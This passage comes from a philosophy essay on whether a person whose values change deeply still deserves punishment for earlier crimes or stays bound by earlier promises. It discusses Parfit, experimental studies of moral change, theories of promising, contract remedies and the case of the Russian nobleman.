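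In the repeat study, Mott also asked whether John had become a better person. People thought he had if he changed from punk to jock, but not if he changed from jock to punk, and this did not affect how appropriate they thought punishment was. Mott warns that a more dramatic improvement might matter more. John's crimes were also minor, and Mott suggests that people may see murder, rape or terrorism as defining someone in a way that time or a new social circle can't undo.

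### Early release for a man with new values

Gomez-Lavin and Prinz studied a moral change after a more serious crime. In their first experiment, 120 Americans read about James Wilson, a petty criminal who killed another driver while texting at the wheel. Eight years into a ten-year sentence, he no longer wants to break the law. In one version, his moral values have changed and he can't identify with his old ones. In the other, he still identifies with his old values but has learned that crime has tough consequences. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

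| Question | Values changed | Only behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Is he the same person as when he entered prison? (1 = very different) | 2.05 | 3.05 |
| Does he deserve to remain in prison? (7 = definitely deserves release) | 5.73 | 4.97 |
| Should he get parole? (1 = definitely) | 2.10 | 3.03 |
| Will he feel an urge to commit a crime? (7 = very unlikely) | 5.80 | 4.67 |
| What is his character like now? (7 = very good) | 5.47 | 4.42 |

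Participants leaned towards releasing Wilson in both versions, but more strongly if his values had changed. They also thought a changed Wilson would be less tempted to reoffend, which is a reason to release him whatever he deserves. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz found that ratings of temptation did not predict support for parole after controlling for how much people thought he had changed and what they thought he deserved. But this doesn't fully separate desert from risk, because the question about desert was what Wilson deserved "given his current state of mind", and people may well have been thinking about his future conduct when they answered it.

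In the second experiment, 181 people learned what the parole board had decided and rated the decision from 1 (completely defensible) to 7 (not at all defensible). When Wilson's values had changed, the average rating was 2.19 for granting parole and 4.18 for denying it. When only his behaviour had changed, the averages were 2.98 and 3.34. So people found a refusal less defensible if he had changed morally, though even then their average rating was close to the middle of the scale.

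Gomez-Lavin and Prinz asked about parole because their pilot work on punishment had produced different results. Participants in the pilot agreed that the offender had changed substantially, but their desire to punish was still very strong for violent crimes and persisted even for tax cheats. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz think this desire clouds judgments about responsibility. Clarke could instead take the pilot results at face value, as evidence that many people think someone can change a great deal and still deserve punishment. The parole results aren't strong evidence against his view, because Wilson, the offender in that study, had already served four-fifths of his sentence. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz accept that participants may have thought Wilson deserved less punishment but was still responsible for what he did.

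### Which changes make someone "a different person"

People who say that someone has become a different person are more likely to be thinking of her morals than her memory. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) found this pattern across five studies in *The essential moral self*. In the most realistic one, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they hadn't seen for forty years and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's "true self". Moral changes, such as becoming cruel or honest, averaged 62 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for changes in personality, 36 for memory and 31 for likes and dislikes.

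In another of the studies, 148 people read about Jim, whose surgeons replace part of his brain after a car accident. They rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if his mind was unaffected, 3.7 if he had lost his memories and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience. Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the research in 2025, according to *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's directory of replications.

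In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (2015), Tobia found that the direction of a change also affects whether people think someone is still the same person. His participants read about Phineas, a railway worker who either goes from kind to cruel or improves after an iron spike goes through his head. They then had to choose between the view that Phineas had changed but was still the same person and the view that the man after the accident was someone else. They were more inclined towards the first view if Phineas had improved. This counts against concluding from the earlier results that reformed offenders have the best claim to be different people.

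Tobia wondered whether philosophers' intuitions had the same source. He describes in LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity* a second experiment, which used Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who loses his ideals as he grows older. Mott reports that here too people were more inclined to say the man was the same person if he had changed for the better. In both experiments, the average answers were on Art's side of the scale whether the man had changed for better or worse.

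Mott notices an awkward consequence of combining these results with his own. If people who improve seem more connected to their past than people who get worse, and if punishment seems more appropriate the more connected someone is to his crime, then a thief who reforms should seem to deserve more punishment than one who gets worse. Mott says it would be shocking if people believed this. He suggests that when someone later improves, people may see his crime as out of character, whereas when he gets worse they may see it as an early sign of what he was really like. It is also unclear how general Tobia's result is. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz cite earlier work by Prinz and Nichols in which people judged that moral change disrupted identity whether it was for better or worse.

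All this research depends on what participants mean by "the same person". Schwenkler and colleagues argue in *One—But Not the Same* that people can call someone a different person without denying that she is numerically the same. When Marta's sister says, "She's a different person since she bought the shop," both uses of "she" refer to the same woman. Schwenkler and colleagues reran versions of the earlier experiments, using names and pronouns to test whether participants thought there was one individual or two. They found no evidence that the direction of a moral change, or the loss of a conscience, affected this judgment.

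Participants in the earlier experiments may also have been judging qualitative change rather than numerical identity. Strohminger and Nichols asked for percentages, but numerical identity has no degrees, so nobody can be 62 per cent a different individual. Gomez-Lavin and Prinz say they weren't asking about numerical identity. They mention experiments in Lithuanian, which has separate words for the two kinds of sameness. The results suggest that participants in such studies are thinking about qualitative change.

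*The Moral Self and Moral Duties* (2020) tries to answer a similar criticism by Starmans and Bloom, who said that this research confuses identity with similarity. Participants imagined a body swap in which someone lost his memories or his morality. They then faced a dilemma in which one of the patients had to die or, in a second study, spend the rest of his life alone in a care home. The researchers concluded that participants were thinking about something like personal identity, not just similarity. But people may feel more loyalty to a patient who still has their friend's good character without believing that he is literally their friend.

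Tierney, Howard and colleagues argue that people use more than one notion of personal identity. According to Mott, they also found that what people believe about change affects how leniently they judge themselves. Some participants read that a person's defining characteristics change a great deal after college, while others read that these characteristics are fixed by the end of adolescence. Compared with the second group, the first thought they deserved less punishment for things they had done only a year earlier. Reading about change had not made them any less connected to their past. It seems that people can find such theories persuasive when they benefit from them.

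The criticism by Schwenkler and colleagues is a serious problem for the claim that a reformed offender is literally someone else. It is much less of a problem for the connectedness account, which treats Marta as the same person throughout.

### How much people really change

Parfit's argument helps many real offenders only if people change a great deal. As evidence that they do, Khoury and Matheson cite Harris and colleagues (2016), who followed up a group of Scottish schoolchildren. Teachers had rated 1,208 of them at about age 14 on six characteristics, including perseverance, conscientiousness and stability of moods. Of these, 174 rated themselves on the same characteristics at age 77, and each asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. Simple comparisons showed no significant stability in any of the six over 63 years. When Harris and colleagues allowed for differences between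 raters, they found significant stability in moods and nearly significant stability in conscientiousness.

This is weaker evidence for Khoury and Matheson than it looks. The correlations measure whether children who persevered more than their classmates still did in old age, not how much of a person's psychology survived. A teacher and a pensioner may also mean different things by perseverance. The ratings left out memories, attachments and political beliefs, and they began at 14, when few people have settled characters. Marta was already an adult when she opened the safe, and the gap in her case is less than half as long.

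We could not determine whether Marta deserved less blame even from complete records of how her mind had changed. The experiments can help a little, because philosophers often rely on claims about what most people would say, and some of those claims turn out to be wrong. The experiments can also reveal judgments that depend on something irrelevant, like John's taste in music. But a majority can be mistaken about what someone deserves. Many West Germans in the 1960s wanted to stop prosecuting Nazi crimes, and their view did not settle what the camp guards deserved.

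None of these experiments tested whether participants think people must keep their promises after they have changed. Answers about punishment are a poor guide to their views on promises, since someone who would let Marta off for the theft might still expect her to turn up at Tom's newspaper on Saturday.

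## Whether a promise binds after the promisor's values change

Marta promised to help Tom for as long as he runs the newspaper. He still runs it and has not released her. If she is free to stay at home on Saturday, her change of values must have ended or weakened the promise. Parfit thought that a change like hers might do this. His argument starts from the same view of identity as his argument about punishment, but promises pose a problem that thefts do not, because people who make them are trying to settle what they will do later.

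### Binding one's later selves

Parfit asks whether a promisor's later self starts with a clean slate if she is only weakly connected, psychologically, to the self who made the promise. He thinks the Complex View makes this more plausible, for the same reason that a convict may deserve less punishment if he is only weakly connected to himself at the time of the crime. He thinks it also lends plausibility to some people's belief that only short-term promises carry moral weight.

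A promisor might try to prevent this through careful wording. Marta could have said, "I, and all my later selves, shall help you." Parfit finds it plausible to reply that she can bind only her present self, just as she cannot bind her sister. But she could clearly have promised to help Tom and all his later selves, since nobody doubts that we can promise one person that we will help another.

The argument has three steps:

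1. Nobody can bind another person by making a promise on that person's behalf without consent.
2. A later self who is only weakly connected to the promisor is morally like another person.
3. So a promisor cannot bind such a later self.

As with desert, Parfit doesn't think the Complex View entails this conclusion, and he mentions a reason to doubt it. Perhaps it makes sense to believe that we inherit our parents' commitments, and if so, later selves could inherit the commitments of earlier ones. But he adds that most of us don't think our promises bind our children, and that someone who holds the Complex View may be more inclined to think the same about later selves.

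The comparison with inheritance supports the clean slate less than this suggests. Children usually inherit only what is left of an estate after the creditors have been paid. Marta at 50 has her younger self's savings, education, friends and good name, and if she keeps all that, it seems fair that she take on the debts too. Nations are similar. Parfit suggests that it is more accurate to divide Russia's history into the Empire's and the Soviet Union's. Yet when the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsars' debts in 1918, foreign bondholders kept demanding their money, and in the 1990s Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle the claims. People can think that a nation is only its people and institutions and still expect new governments to pay old debts.

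Parfit's argument also concerns weak connections in general, not changed values in particular. If Marta had also promised at 22 to look after a disabled cousin, and still wanted to as much as ever, that promise would have weakened just as much as her promise to Tom. And if she had turned against the newspaper at 35, when she still had about 63 of her original 100 connections, the argument would have done little to release her from her promise to Tom. Counting only the convictions behind the promise would have freed her as soon as she lost faith in the newspaper, even a month after promising, and promises would then bind only people who already wanted to keep them.

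Someone who stops believing that personal identity is a deep further fact may give less weight to both desert and promises. Parfit thought promises were less vulnerable to this change. He suggests that the principle of keeping promises is conventional, or "artificial", which may protect it from a change of view about the facts.

### Why people ask for promises

Palmer's objection, that promises would be useless if they weakened whenever the promisor changed, applies to Marta. When she made her promise, Tom already knew she was willing to help. If her obligation kept its full strength only while she stayed as she was, he would have gained nothing by getting her to promise.

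Palmer imagines a struggling artist who is about to throw himself off a bridge when a rich investor offers to make his name. In return, the artist promises to help the investor if he ever needs a favour. Years later the artist is famous and the investor, ruined by dishonest employees, is living on the streets. When the investor asks for help, the artist could say that neither of them is the self who made the agreement. Palmer thinks we would all find this excuse repugnant. He is surely right, but the artist owes the investor his career and perhaps his life, so he ought to help even if he had never promised. People may be less sure that Marta must keep her promise, since Tom gave her nothing in return.

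Palmer also doubts that an obligation could fade by degrees. It is unclear, for example, what it would mean for someone who has promised to keep a secret to be only partly obliged to keep it. It could mean that weaker reasons are enough to override the obligation. Suppose that at 22 Marta should have turned down up to £1,000 of paid work to avoid letting Tom down. If her obligation had shrunk in proportion to her connections, to about 37 per cent, she could now let him down for anything over £370. This is coherent, though Tom would find it hard to plan around such an obligation.

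Parfit could reply that promises would still be useful if they lapsed after a thorough change of character, since they would bind people for years despite laziness, temptation and second thoughts. But people also want promises that last for decades, because they expect large changes. Palmer shows that it would be useful for promises to bind people who have changed, but showing that they do requires a further argument.

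One such argument is that Marta, by promising, gave Tom a claim to her help. That claim ends if she has done everything she promised, if he releases her, or if the promise contained a condition that now applies. Her change of values is none of these. If she had given him her bicycle at 22, she couldn't take it back at 50 because she now disapproved of where he rode it. Parfit's defender will reply that the bicycle was plainly hers to give away, but that it is unclear whether a 22-year-old owns a 50-year-old's weekends. Whether being the same person settles that depends on why promises bind.

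### What makes a promise binding

David Hume found it mysterious that someone could create an obligation just by saying so, and compared promising to transubstantiation. *Promising* (Scanlon, 1998) describes two broad explanations. Many philosophers appeal to a duty to follow the rules of a social practice, while others think that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

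According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume held that people first keep their agreements because everyone gains from the convention of promising, and then come to approve of keeping them. He also thought that we have no motive for keeping a promise apart from a sense of duty. His account never relied on Marta's enthusiasm for the newspaper, so her loss of it makes little difference.

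John Rawls held that people must do their part in an institution if it is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used its opportunities. Marta used the practice of promising to win Tom's confidence, and at 50 she still relies on her suppliers to keep their word. She must therefore follow the rule of promising, which requires people to do what they have promised unless certain excusing conditions hold. Under our existing practice, a change in values is not an excuse. But a society could adopt a rule that personal promises lapse after twenty years unless the promisor renews them, and that rule doesn't seem unjust. On a practice theory, then, whether Marta is bound depends on the rules under which she promised.

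Scanlon objected that practice theories are wrong about who is wronged when a promise is broken. If Marta stays at home, she seems to wrong Tom, not everyone who benefits from promising. On Scanlon's own theory, she owes Tom her help because she deliberately led him to expect it, knowing that he wanted to be sure of it, and they both understood this. These conditions are all about what happened when she was 22. After that, she must do what she promised unless Tom consents to her not doing it or she has some special justification.

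It is less clear that Scanlon's explanation of this duty fits Marta. He derives it from a more basic duty not to manipulate people unfairly, and compares breaking a promise to deceiving the promisee. Marta was sincere when she promised at 22, so she did not deceive Tom then, and telling him frankly at 50 that she is leaving wouldn't deceive him either. Scanlon would do better to appeal to Tom's interest in being able to rely on what she deliberately encouraged him to rely on, since her sincerity does not protect that interest.

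Other philosophers who appeal to expectations disagree about what Tom must have done or suffered for Marta to wrong him by breaking her promise. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that a promise invites the promisee to rely on it, and that breaking it wrongs him only if he suffers some loss. On her view, if Marta gives Tom enough warning to find another helper, she may not wrong him. Friederich and Southwood describe a promise as an invitation to trust, which includes faith in the promisor's character. If they are right, when Marta says "I'm not the woman I was," she seems to be admitting that she no longer has the character Tom trusted, more than giving an excuse.

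Joseph Raz and David Owens explain promises by the authority that a promise gives the promisee. In a passage quoted in Kraus's *Personal Sovereignty and Normative Power Skepticism* (2009), Raz says a promisor must treat the promisee's claim "as having peremptory force", not as one more appeal for help. On this view, Marta's promise requires her to set aside her low opinion of the newspaper. But Raz bases the power to promise on its value to us, which includes greater control over our lives. A power that let a 22-year-old commit every weekend for the rest of her life might leave her with less control. This could justify limits on what people can promise, but the limits would apply to Marta even if she still loved the newspaper.

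Owens holds that people often want authority over what others do for its own sake, and not just to help them predict or coordinate. If Tom wanted the decision about Marta's weekends to be his, her change of values doesn't weaken his reason for wanting it. Owens accepts that someone can therefore wrong a promisee without harming anything else that matters to the promisee. On this view, Marta would wrong Tom by staying at home even if he had more helpers than he could use, which many people will find hard to believe.

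Donald Regan and Michael Pratt doubt that the value of such a power shows that we have it. Kraus reports their objection that "it would be a good thing if promises were binding, so they are" is a bad argument, since a million dollars would also be useful, but that doesn't mean it is in anyone's bank account. Palmer's point that lasting promises are useful faces the same objection. For Regan, a promise gives no independent reason for action, and only the consequences count. He would tell Marta to stay at home if her absence would do more good than her help, but the same advice would have been equally sound when she was 22, so even he gives her change of values no weight of its own.

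Kraus answers the objection by denying that promises bind because of their good effects. He thinks people are morally entitled to decide how to live, as long as others have the same liberty, and that this includes deciding to take on obligations. This is a good answer if a person remains the same self throughout life. But Parfit could ask whether the younger or the older Marta is entitled to decide how she lives at 50, and Kraus's principle does not settle that.

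Seana Shiffrin argues that people have the power to promise because they need it to have special relationships in a morally good way, on terms of equal respect. If a promise ended whenever the promisor's values changed, the friend with less settled values would have an advantage, because the other could rely on her only while her values stayed the same. But friends have other responsibilities to each other besides keeping promises, and a good friend might not insist on help from someone who now hates what she is helping with. If so, Shiffrin's account gives Tom a reason to release Marta, but she is still bound until he does.

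Liberman (2020) proposes that a promise publicly expresses a resolve and commits the promisor to whatever that resolve would, even if she doesn't have it. This explains why insincere promises bind, but it explains Marta's case less well, because people can abandon a private resolve after reconsidering. To explain why she can't abandon her promise in the same way, we seem to need to consider Tom's claim on her as well as her state of mind.

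### A family business that the heir now thinks wrong

In another invented case, Ruth owns three betting shops. She asks her son Ben, who is 25, to promise to take them over when she retires in fifteen years. Ben thinks betting is an honest trade, and he promises. Five years later, a national chain offers Ruth £600,000 for the shops, and she refuses because of Ben's promise. At 35, Ben becomes convinced that the shops make most of their money from addicts.

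None of the main theories frees Ben just because he has changed his mind about betting, but he may be right about it, and that could make a difference. Most people think that a promise to do something seriously wrong, such as beating up a rival, does not bind. If running the shops is that bad, Ben never had an obligation to do it. His change of values helped him see this, but it didn't free him, since he would have been just as free if he still thought betting was an honest trade.

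If the shops instead do some harm, but not enough to void Ben's promise, he is bound by it and has to weigh Ruth's claim against the harm to customers. He might be able to keep his promise and reduce the harm, for instance by limiting how much people can stake. If not, the harm may outweigh the promise, in which case he should refuse. Palmer uses the same idea to explain cases that seem to favour Parfit, such as a soldier who, under torture, reveals a secret he had sworn to keep. We can think the soldier isn't to blame without supposing that the torture replaced him with a new self.

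Ben could also be mistaken about the shops. If so, his promise binds him as much as ever, though he will probably not think so. If sincerely believing that a promise was wrong were enough to cancel it, every promisor would be the judge in her own case, and Ruth would lose her claim because of Ben's mistake. Still, Ben would find it hard to spend years doing what he thinks is wrong, even if he is mistaken. We can treat this hardship as a burden of keeping the promise, much as we would treat a bad back that made standing behind a counter agony. A heavy enough burden can outweigh a promise, and a lighter one can still give Ruth a reason to release him from it.

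To see whether the change itself matters, suppose Ruth has also asked Ben's sister Kate to share the business, and Kate promised to do so although she has always thought betting wrong. At 35, she and Ben agree about the shops. If a change of values made a promise less binding, Ben would be less bound than Kate. Yet the harm to customers is the same whichever of them is behind the counter, and both would be acting against their consciences. The main difference is that Kate knew when she promised that the work would go against her conscience. This may make Ruth more willing to release Ben, and perhaps it should, but it is hard to see why he would be any freer than Kate to break his promise if Ruth refused.

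### The value of changing one's mind

Philosophers often defend promising by arguing that it gives people more control over their lives. The legal philosopher Dori Kimel asked whether it might also give them less, since it limits their freedom to change their minds. According to Robin Kar's review of his chapter in the online law journal Jotwell, Kimel accepts that some of a person's past choices can be, in a profound sense, "no longer hers". He doesn't consider someone a model of autonomy if she sticks to commitments that no longer mean anything to her.

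Kimel nonetheless defends promising. He thinks autonomy matters most in lasting things such as careers and relationships, which promises help people build. He also thinks promises are less burdensome than they look, partly because people can hedge them. Ben could have promised only to try to take over the shops, or to take them over unless certain things happened. Also, people make most promises to someone they already have a relationship with, and the norms of that relationship may require the promisee to release the promisor when the promise becomes a serious burden.

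Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that neither point helps someone who has really changed her mind. The earlier self decides whether to hedge, and a young man with no doubts about betting won't bother. She also thinks a hedge must refer to something outside the promisor's control. "I'll pick you up unless I decide you're not worth the trouble" commits the speaker to nothing. But Ben could have said, "I'll take over unless I come to think it's wrong." People can't change their moral convictions at will, so this would have given Ruth some assurance, though she would have had to take his word that his view had changed.

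Bagchi says that Kimel's point about release concerns promises that turn out badly because of new facts or circumstances. If Ben fell ill, Ruth might have a duty to release him. Bagchi thinks she is unlikely to have such a duty when only Ben has changed, particularly if he now wants less to do with her. This seems too strict for a mother and son. A parent treats her child badly if she holds him to work he finds shameful when she could sell the shops instead. However, even if Ruth ought to release Ben, he remains bound until she does, just as a debtor still owes money that the creditor ought to forgive.

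Bagchi disagrees with Kimel mainly about why changing one's mind is valuable. She thinks he values it only as a way of getting out of bad promises, whereas she values it as part of being a moral agent. People have to choose their values with limited knowledge and imperfect reasoning, so they should expect some of them to be mistaken. Someone who refused to reconsider their values would have given up trying to act for the right reasons. Bagchi adds that people make promises and later reject them for much the same reason, which is that they want their obligations to reflect their own values.

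Bagchi assumes that the person who must keep a promise is numerically the same person who made it, so her argument doesn't depend on the idea of successive selves.

It doesn't follow that Ben may walk away, and Bagchi doesn't say that he may. She holds that changing your mind doesn't give you a right to harm others, and that the practice of promising can't resolve the conflict between promising and reconsidering. She advises people to decide how much to promise, which can be a great deal if they prize constancy and little if they expect to reinvent themselves. She therefore calls a promise that someone comes to regret "an unforced error". This is hard on Ben, who was 25 when he promised his mother. People make many of their longest promises when they are young, before they know how much they are likely to change, and to relatives or lovers who would be hurt by a refusal.

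### Notice and compensation

If Ben is right to refuse the shops because other reasons outweigh his promise, he still owes Ruth something, because she had a claim that he won't meet. He should at least tell her as soon as he decides, because she can still change her plans. He should warn her even if his promise was void from the start, since she has been making decisions relying on what he said.

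Suppose Ben had agreed to pay Ruth £700,000 for the shops when she retired. The shops are losing value, and she could sell them for £500,000 when he is 35 but only £350,000 when he is 40. Ignoring interest and the profits she makes in the meantime, her losses depend on when he tells her and on what we compare her position with.

| When Ben tells Ruth | What she can sell for | Loss compared with the offer she refused | Loss compared with the price Ben agreed |
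|---|---|---|---|
| At 35 | £500,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| At 40 | £350,000 | £250,000 | £350,000 |

If Ben kept quiet for five years, he would cost Ruth £150,000 on either measure. In law, reliance damages cover the first kind of loss and put the promisee where she would have been if she had never relied on the promise. Expectation damages cover the second kind and put her where she would have been if the promisor had kept it. It isn't obvious which Ben morally owes. If the shops really do make their money from addicts, it would be odd for him to have to compensate Ruth for losing a price that reflected those profits, so the smaller sum seems fairer. If he is mistaken about the shops, Ruth has a good case for the larger one.

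Paying Ruth would not always be enough. If Ben were just bored with the shops, paying her wouldn't make it right to break his promise, because she asked him for a successor, not money. When his promise is outweighed, compensation makes up for some of what she loses when he rightly breaks it. He might also owe her help that money can't replace, such as finding and training a manager.

Contract law is more lenient. If Ben had signed a contract and broken it, a court would usually order him to pay damages, not to spend his forties running betting shops. Shiffrin criticises this because she thinks morality requires promisors to do what they promised. Bagchi thinks the law is right to differ, because contracts are harder to avoid than promises in a market economy and the state enforces them. She argues that a liberal state shouldn't take sides between people who value constancy and people who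 value reinvention, so it should hold Ben to his contract for Ruth's sake rather than his own.

Several legal rules already leave people room to change their minds, though Bagchi doesn't claim that judges designed them for that purpose. Common-law courts generally won't enforce a promise unless the promisee gave something in return, which is a problem for Tom. The duty to mitigate prevents promisees from recovering losses they could reasonably have avoided, so if Ben gave notice at 35 and Ruth waited five years to sell, she probably couldn't recover the extra £150,000. American litigants normally pay their own legal costs, and courts rarely compensate for distress, so a successful claimant often ends up worse off than if the other side had kept the promise. Bankruptcy lets some people escape their debts.

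In *Specific Performance*, Dagan and Heller appeal to the autonomy of the promisor's future self to explain and defend the courts' usual practice, which is to award expectation damages and typically not to order people to perform personal services. Kar raises a difficulty for this kind of argument. The law could protect changes of mind by awarding reliance damages, which would leave the promisee no worse off for having relied on the promise. Ben would then owe £250,000 for changing his mind at 40, instead of £350,000. Kar thinks the law awards the larger sum because people often need to offer strangers more than protection from loss to persuade them to do business. If he is right, Ben has to pay the larger sum for the benefit of people who want others to accept their promises, including Ben when he was 25.

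### Marriage vows

Couples who marry "for better, for worse" promise to stay together through changes they can't foresee, so neither could easily argue later that the vow didn't cover a change in their own outlook. Suppose a woman marries at 25 believing that marriage should be permanent, and at 45 she no longer believes this. Her husband still wants to be married to her. She is in much the same position as Marta. She can ask him to release her, but her change of view doesn't cancel the vow.

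Her vow may be less demanding than it sounds. People can't love at will, so a promise to love someone for life is perhaps best understood as a promise to act lovingly and to try to keep the love alive. She would break it by giving up as soon as her views changed, but not necessarily by falling out of love after years of effort. A promise to stay is different, because she can stay whatever she feels.

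In explaining Kimel's view, Kar suggests that love can require someone to release a partner if neither can be fulfilled in the relationship any longer. If the husband is happy, this doesn't apply, and he may have no duty to release her. Her reasons for leaving could still outweigh the vow, as they plainly would if he were violent. If her only reason is that she has stopped believing in permanence, the case for leaving is much weaker, though years in a marriage she regards as a mistake would be a heavy burden for her, and probably for him.

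Religious couples may think that a husband and wife can't release each other from their marriage vows even if they both want to. Aquinas defined a vow as a promise made to God, and on that understanding God is a promisee too.

Since 2022, either spouse in England has been able to obtain a divorce without proving fault or getting the other's agreement. It takes at least six months, and the court can divide the couple's property and order one of them to support the other. So the law lets a spouse leave, but requires her to give notice and perhaps to pay. She could owe her husband both even if she was right to leave, and if they have children, her duties to them never depended on the vow.

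## Whether a changed person can release others from old promises

Marta's surest way out of her promise is for Tom to release her. But the promisee can change too. Suppose Marta had kept her beliefs and Tom had lost his, and that years ago he had made her promise to keep the newspaper radical whatever he might say later. Now he tells her to forget the promise. It is unclear whether he can still release her from a promise she made to him when he was a young radical.

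### The Nineteenth-Century Russian

Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. At his request, she promises to refuse if he ever changes his mind. When he asks for the promise, he tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his later self.

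When his ideals do fade, he asks his wife to revoke the document and declares that he releases her from her promise. Such a release would normally free her, but Parfit thinks she might see herself as having obligations to two people. Doing what her husband now asks might seem to her a betrayal of the young man she loved and married. On this view, the older man cannot excuse her disloyalty to the younger one, just as a widow's second husband could not release her from a promise to her first.

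### Clouded judgment

Often a simpler reason for ignoring what a promisee says is that his judgment may be clouded, like that of the smoker who begs for a cigarette or Odysseus at the mast. Parfit notes that extreme stress or pain can also cloud judgment. In these cases the promisee remains the same person in every sense that matters, and his considered judgment still supports the promise. Once the ship is past the Sirens, Odysseus will be glad that nobody untied him, whereas the Russian landowner will never be glad that his wife refused him, however calmly he thinks about it.

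Parfit asks us to suppose that the wife doesn't treat her husband's change of mind as proof that he can no longer judge properly. If it were proof, people could call anyone who abandoned their shared ideals incompetent. He also asks us to suppose that she accepts the common view that a promisee of sound mind can waive any promise, whatever it says. So her promise to ignore his later requests doesn't take away his power to release her. She can think she is still bound only if the man asking is, in some sense, not the man to whom she made the promise.

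Muñoz's *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* mentions an example by Daniel Kading in which a promisee transfers the right of release to a third party. If the young Russian had transferred this right to the peasants, he couldn't have released his wife from her promise later, even if he had hardly changed. Someone who wants a promise made to him to survive his own change of heart therefore doesn't need a theory of successive selves, provided that he trusts somebody else with the power to cancel it.

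### Promising to help someone's later selves

Parfit thinks that careful wording can deal with changes in the promisee, so they threaten a promise less than changes in the promisor do. Marta may be unable to bind her own later selves, but she can promise to help Tom "and all his later selves".

The wording that protects Tom's later selves may make it harder for them to release Marta. If she promises Tom that she will drive his mother to hospital, his mother can turn down the lift, but Tom is the promisee. In the same way, if Marta promises young Tom that she will help his later selves, the older Tom benefits from the promise without clearly being the promisee. Parfit notes that such a promise may seem especially binding if the promisee changes faster than the promisor. It would then be like a promise to someone now dead to help his children, from which nobody can release us. To avoid this,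 Marta could promise Tom that she will help his later selves and also agree that any of them may release her.

### Whether Parfit sides with the wife

Beck (1989) says in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit commends the wife for refusing, because she shows that she understands the true nature of persons. Beck was discussing the version in *Reasons and Persons*, where the young man calls his later self "corrupted". Parfit is more cautious in the 1973 essay. He says that the young man's plea seems understandable and that his wife might well regard herself as unreleased, but he doesn't say that she is right. He also says that she can't simply choose what to believe. It may seem to her closer to the truth that the man she married has ceased to exist than that he and her husband are the same person. Parfit thinks the Complex View makes such claims more plausible but doesn't entail them, so someone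 could hold that view and still think that her husband has released her.

Readers may side with the wife partly because they want the peasants to have the land. Suppose a young reactionary arranges for his estates to go to the Tsar's secret police, and makes his wife promise not to let him change this if he ever softens. By middle age he is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants. If losing his ideals means that he can't release her, she is as bound as the socialist's wife, but few people would admire her for refusing him. This fits Tobia's finding that people are more likely to see someone as the same person after a change for the better. A defender of the wife's view could reply that the reactionary's wife is still bound, but that the good of the peasants outweighs her promise. That is reasonable, but then much of our sympathy for the socialist's wife may have nothing to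 do with whether her husband can release her.

### Beck's objections

For the sake of argument, Beck accepts that people can bind only themselves by promising, and that only the promisee can release the promisor. He objects that Parfit applies the principle about release and ignores the one about binding. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has tried to sign away another self's inheritance. The young man was entitled to give away only what he would inherit while still the same self, and if he had inherited as that self, nobody would have asked to revoke the document.

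Beck then turns to the wife. She hasn't lost her ideals, but Beck assumes that about twenty years have passed, and Parfit himself says that connectedness weakens considerably over such a period. If those years have produced a new self in her husband, they have probably produced one in her as well. Her promise would then no longer bind her.

Perhaps she has changed less than that and is still connected to her younger self strongly enough to have some obligation. But her husband has also kept many of his memories, traits and projects, and she made her promise to the whole young man, not only to the socialist in him. Beck concludes that the husband must keep some power to release her, but he thinks no one can say whether this cancels what remains of her obligation.

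Lastly, Beck argues that the marriage itself would lapse. Revoking the document requires the consent of the Russian's wife, and she is his wife only because of a promise. If she is a new self, her vows no longer bind her, so she isn't his wife and can't revoke the document. If only he has changed, her vows ended with the death of the self she married, and she is that self's widow. She could have avoided this by marrying him "and all his later selves", but no wording would have bound her own later selves. Beck thinks that anyone who accepted Parfit's view could no longer sincerely make a long-term promise.

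The objection about marriage is the easiest to answer. It treats successive selves as separate people, whereas Parfit says only that some events in a life are like birth or death in certain ways. As a couple change, their vows may lose some moral force without the marriage ending. Marriage is also a legal status, which doesn't depend on how much either spouse has changed. The Russian's wife can therefore still revoke the document, but this doesn't settle whether she should.

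If obligations weaken by degrees, Parfit can also accept Beck's points about the wife's own change and her husband's remaining power. Suppose, as in the earlier made-up figures, that she keeps 49 per cent of her connections after twenty years and her obligation has shrunk in proportion. Her husband has changed more and keeps only 30 per cent. If his attempt to release her removes 30 per cent of what is left, her obligation has about 34 per cent of its original strength. That might be enough for her to refuse him if he merely wanted to be richer, but not if the family needed the land to live on. This answers Beck, but only by inventing a rule for partial release, since a promisee who says "I release you" ordinarily either frees the promisor or doesn't.

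Beck's objection about the estates is more serious, because both principles depend on how much the husband has changed. The more he has changed, the less able he is to release his wife from her promise, but the less right his younger self had to give away his property. A defender of Parfit can reply that the young man never made a promise on his later self's behalf. He signed a legal document, and his wife's promise bound only her. Parents can leave their money to charity without binding their children, who inherit less. This would be a good reply if the young man had owned the estates, but he only expected to inherit them.

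According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, Paul Schofield argues that people owe it to themselves not to hamper their future choices, and uses the young Russian as an example. If Schofield is right, the wife promised to help her husband wrong himself. That might not void her promise, since a rich man may lose little by not becoming much richer. But it gives her a reason to listen to the older man even if he can't release her.

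### Korsgaard on acting as one person

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard answers Parfit without disputing his metaphysics. She supposes that you are not, in any deep sense, the same as the person who will occupy your body in the future, but argues that you still have practical reasons to regard yourself as the same agent.

She starts with what makes you one person now. You have many conflicting desires but only one body. If the two halves of your brain sent opposite orders to your legs, you would get nowhere until they agreed. When you deliberate, you think of yourself as choosing between your desires rather than waiting to see which is strongest. To act, you therefore have to identify with some principle or way of choosing.

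Korsgaard extends this argument over time. Careers and friendships take years, and even a trivial action extends some way into the future. If you choose what to do by following a plan of life, you must identify with the person who will carry it out. So you can't first work out who you are now and then decide whether to cooperate with your later selves.

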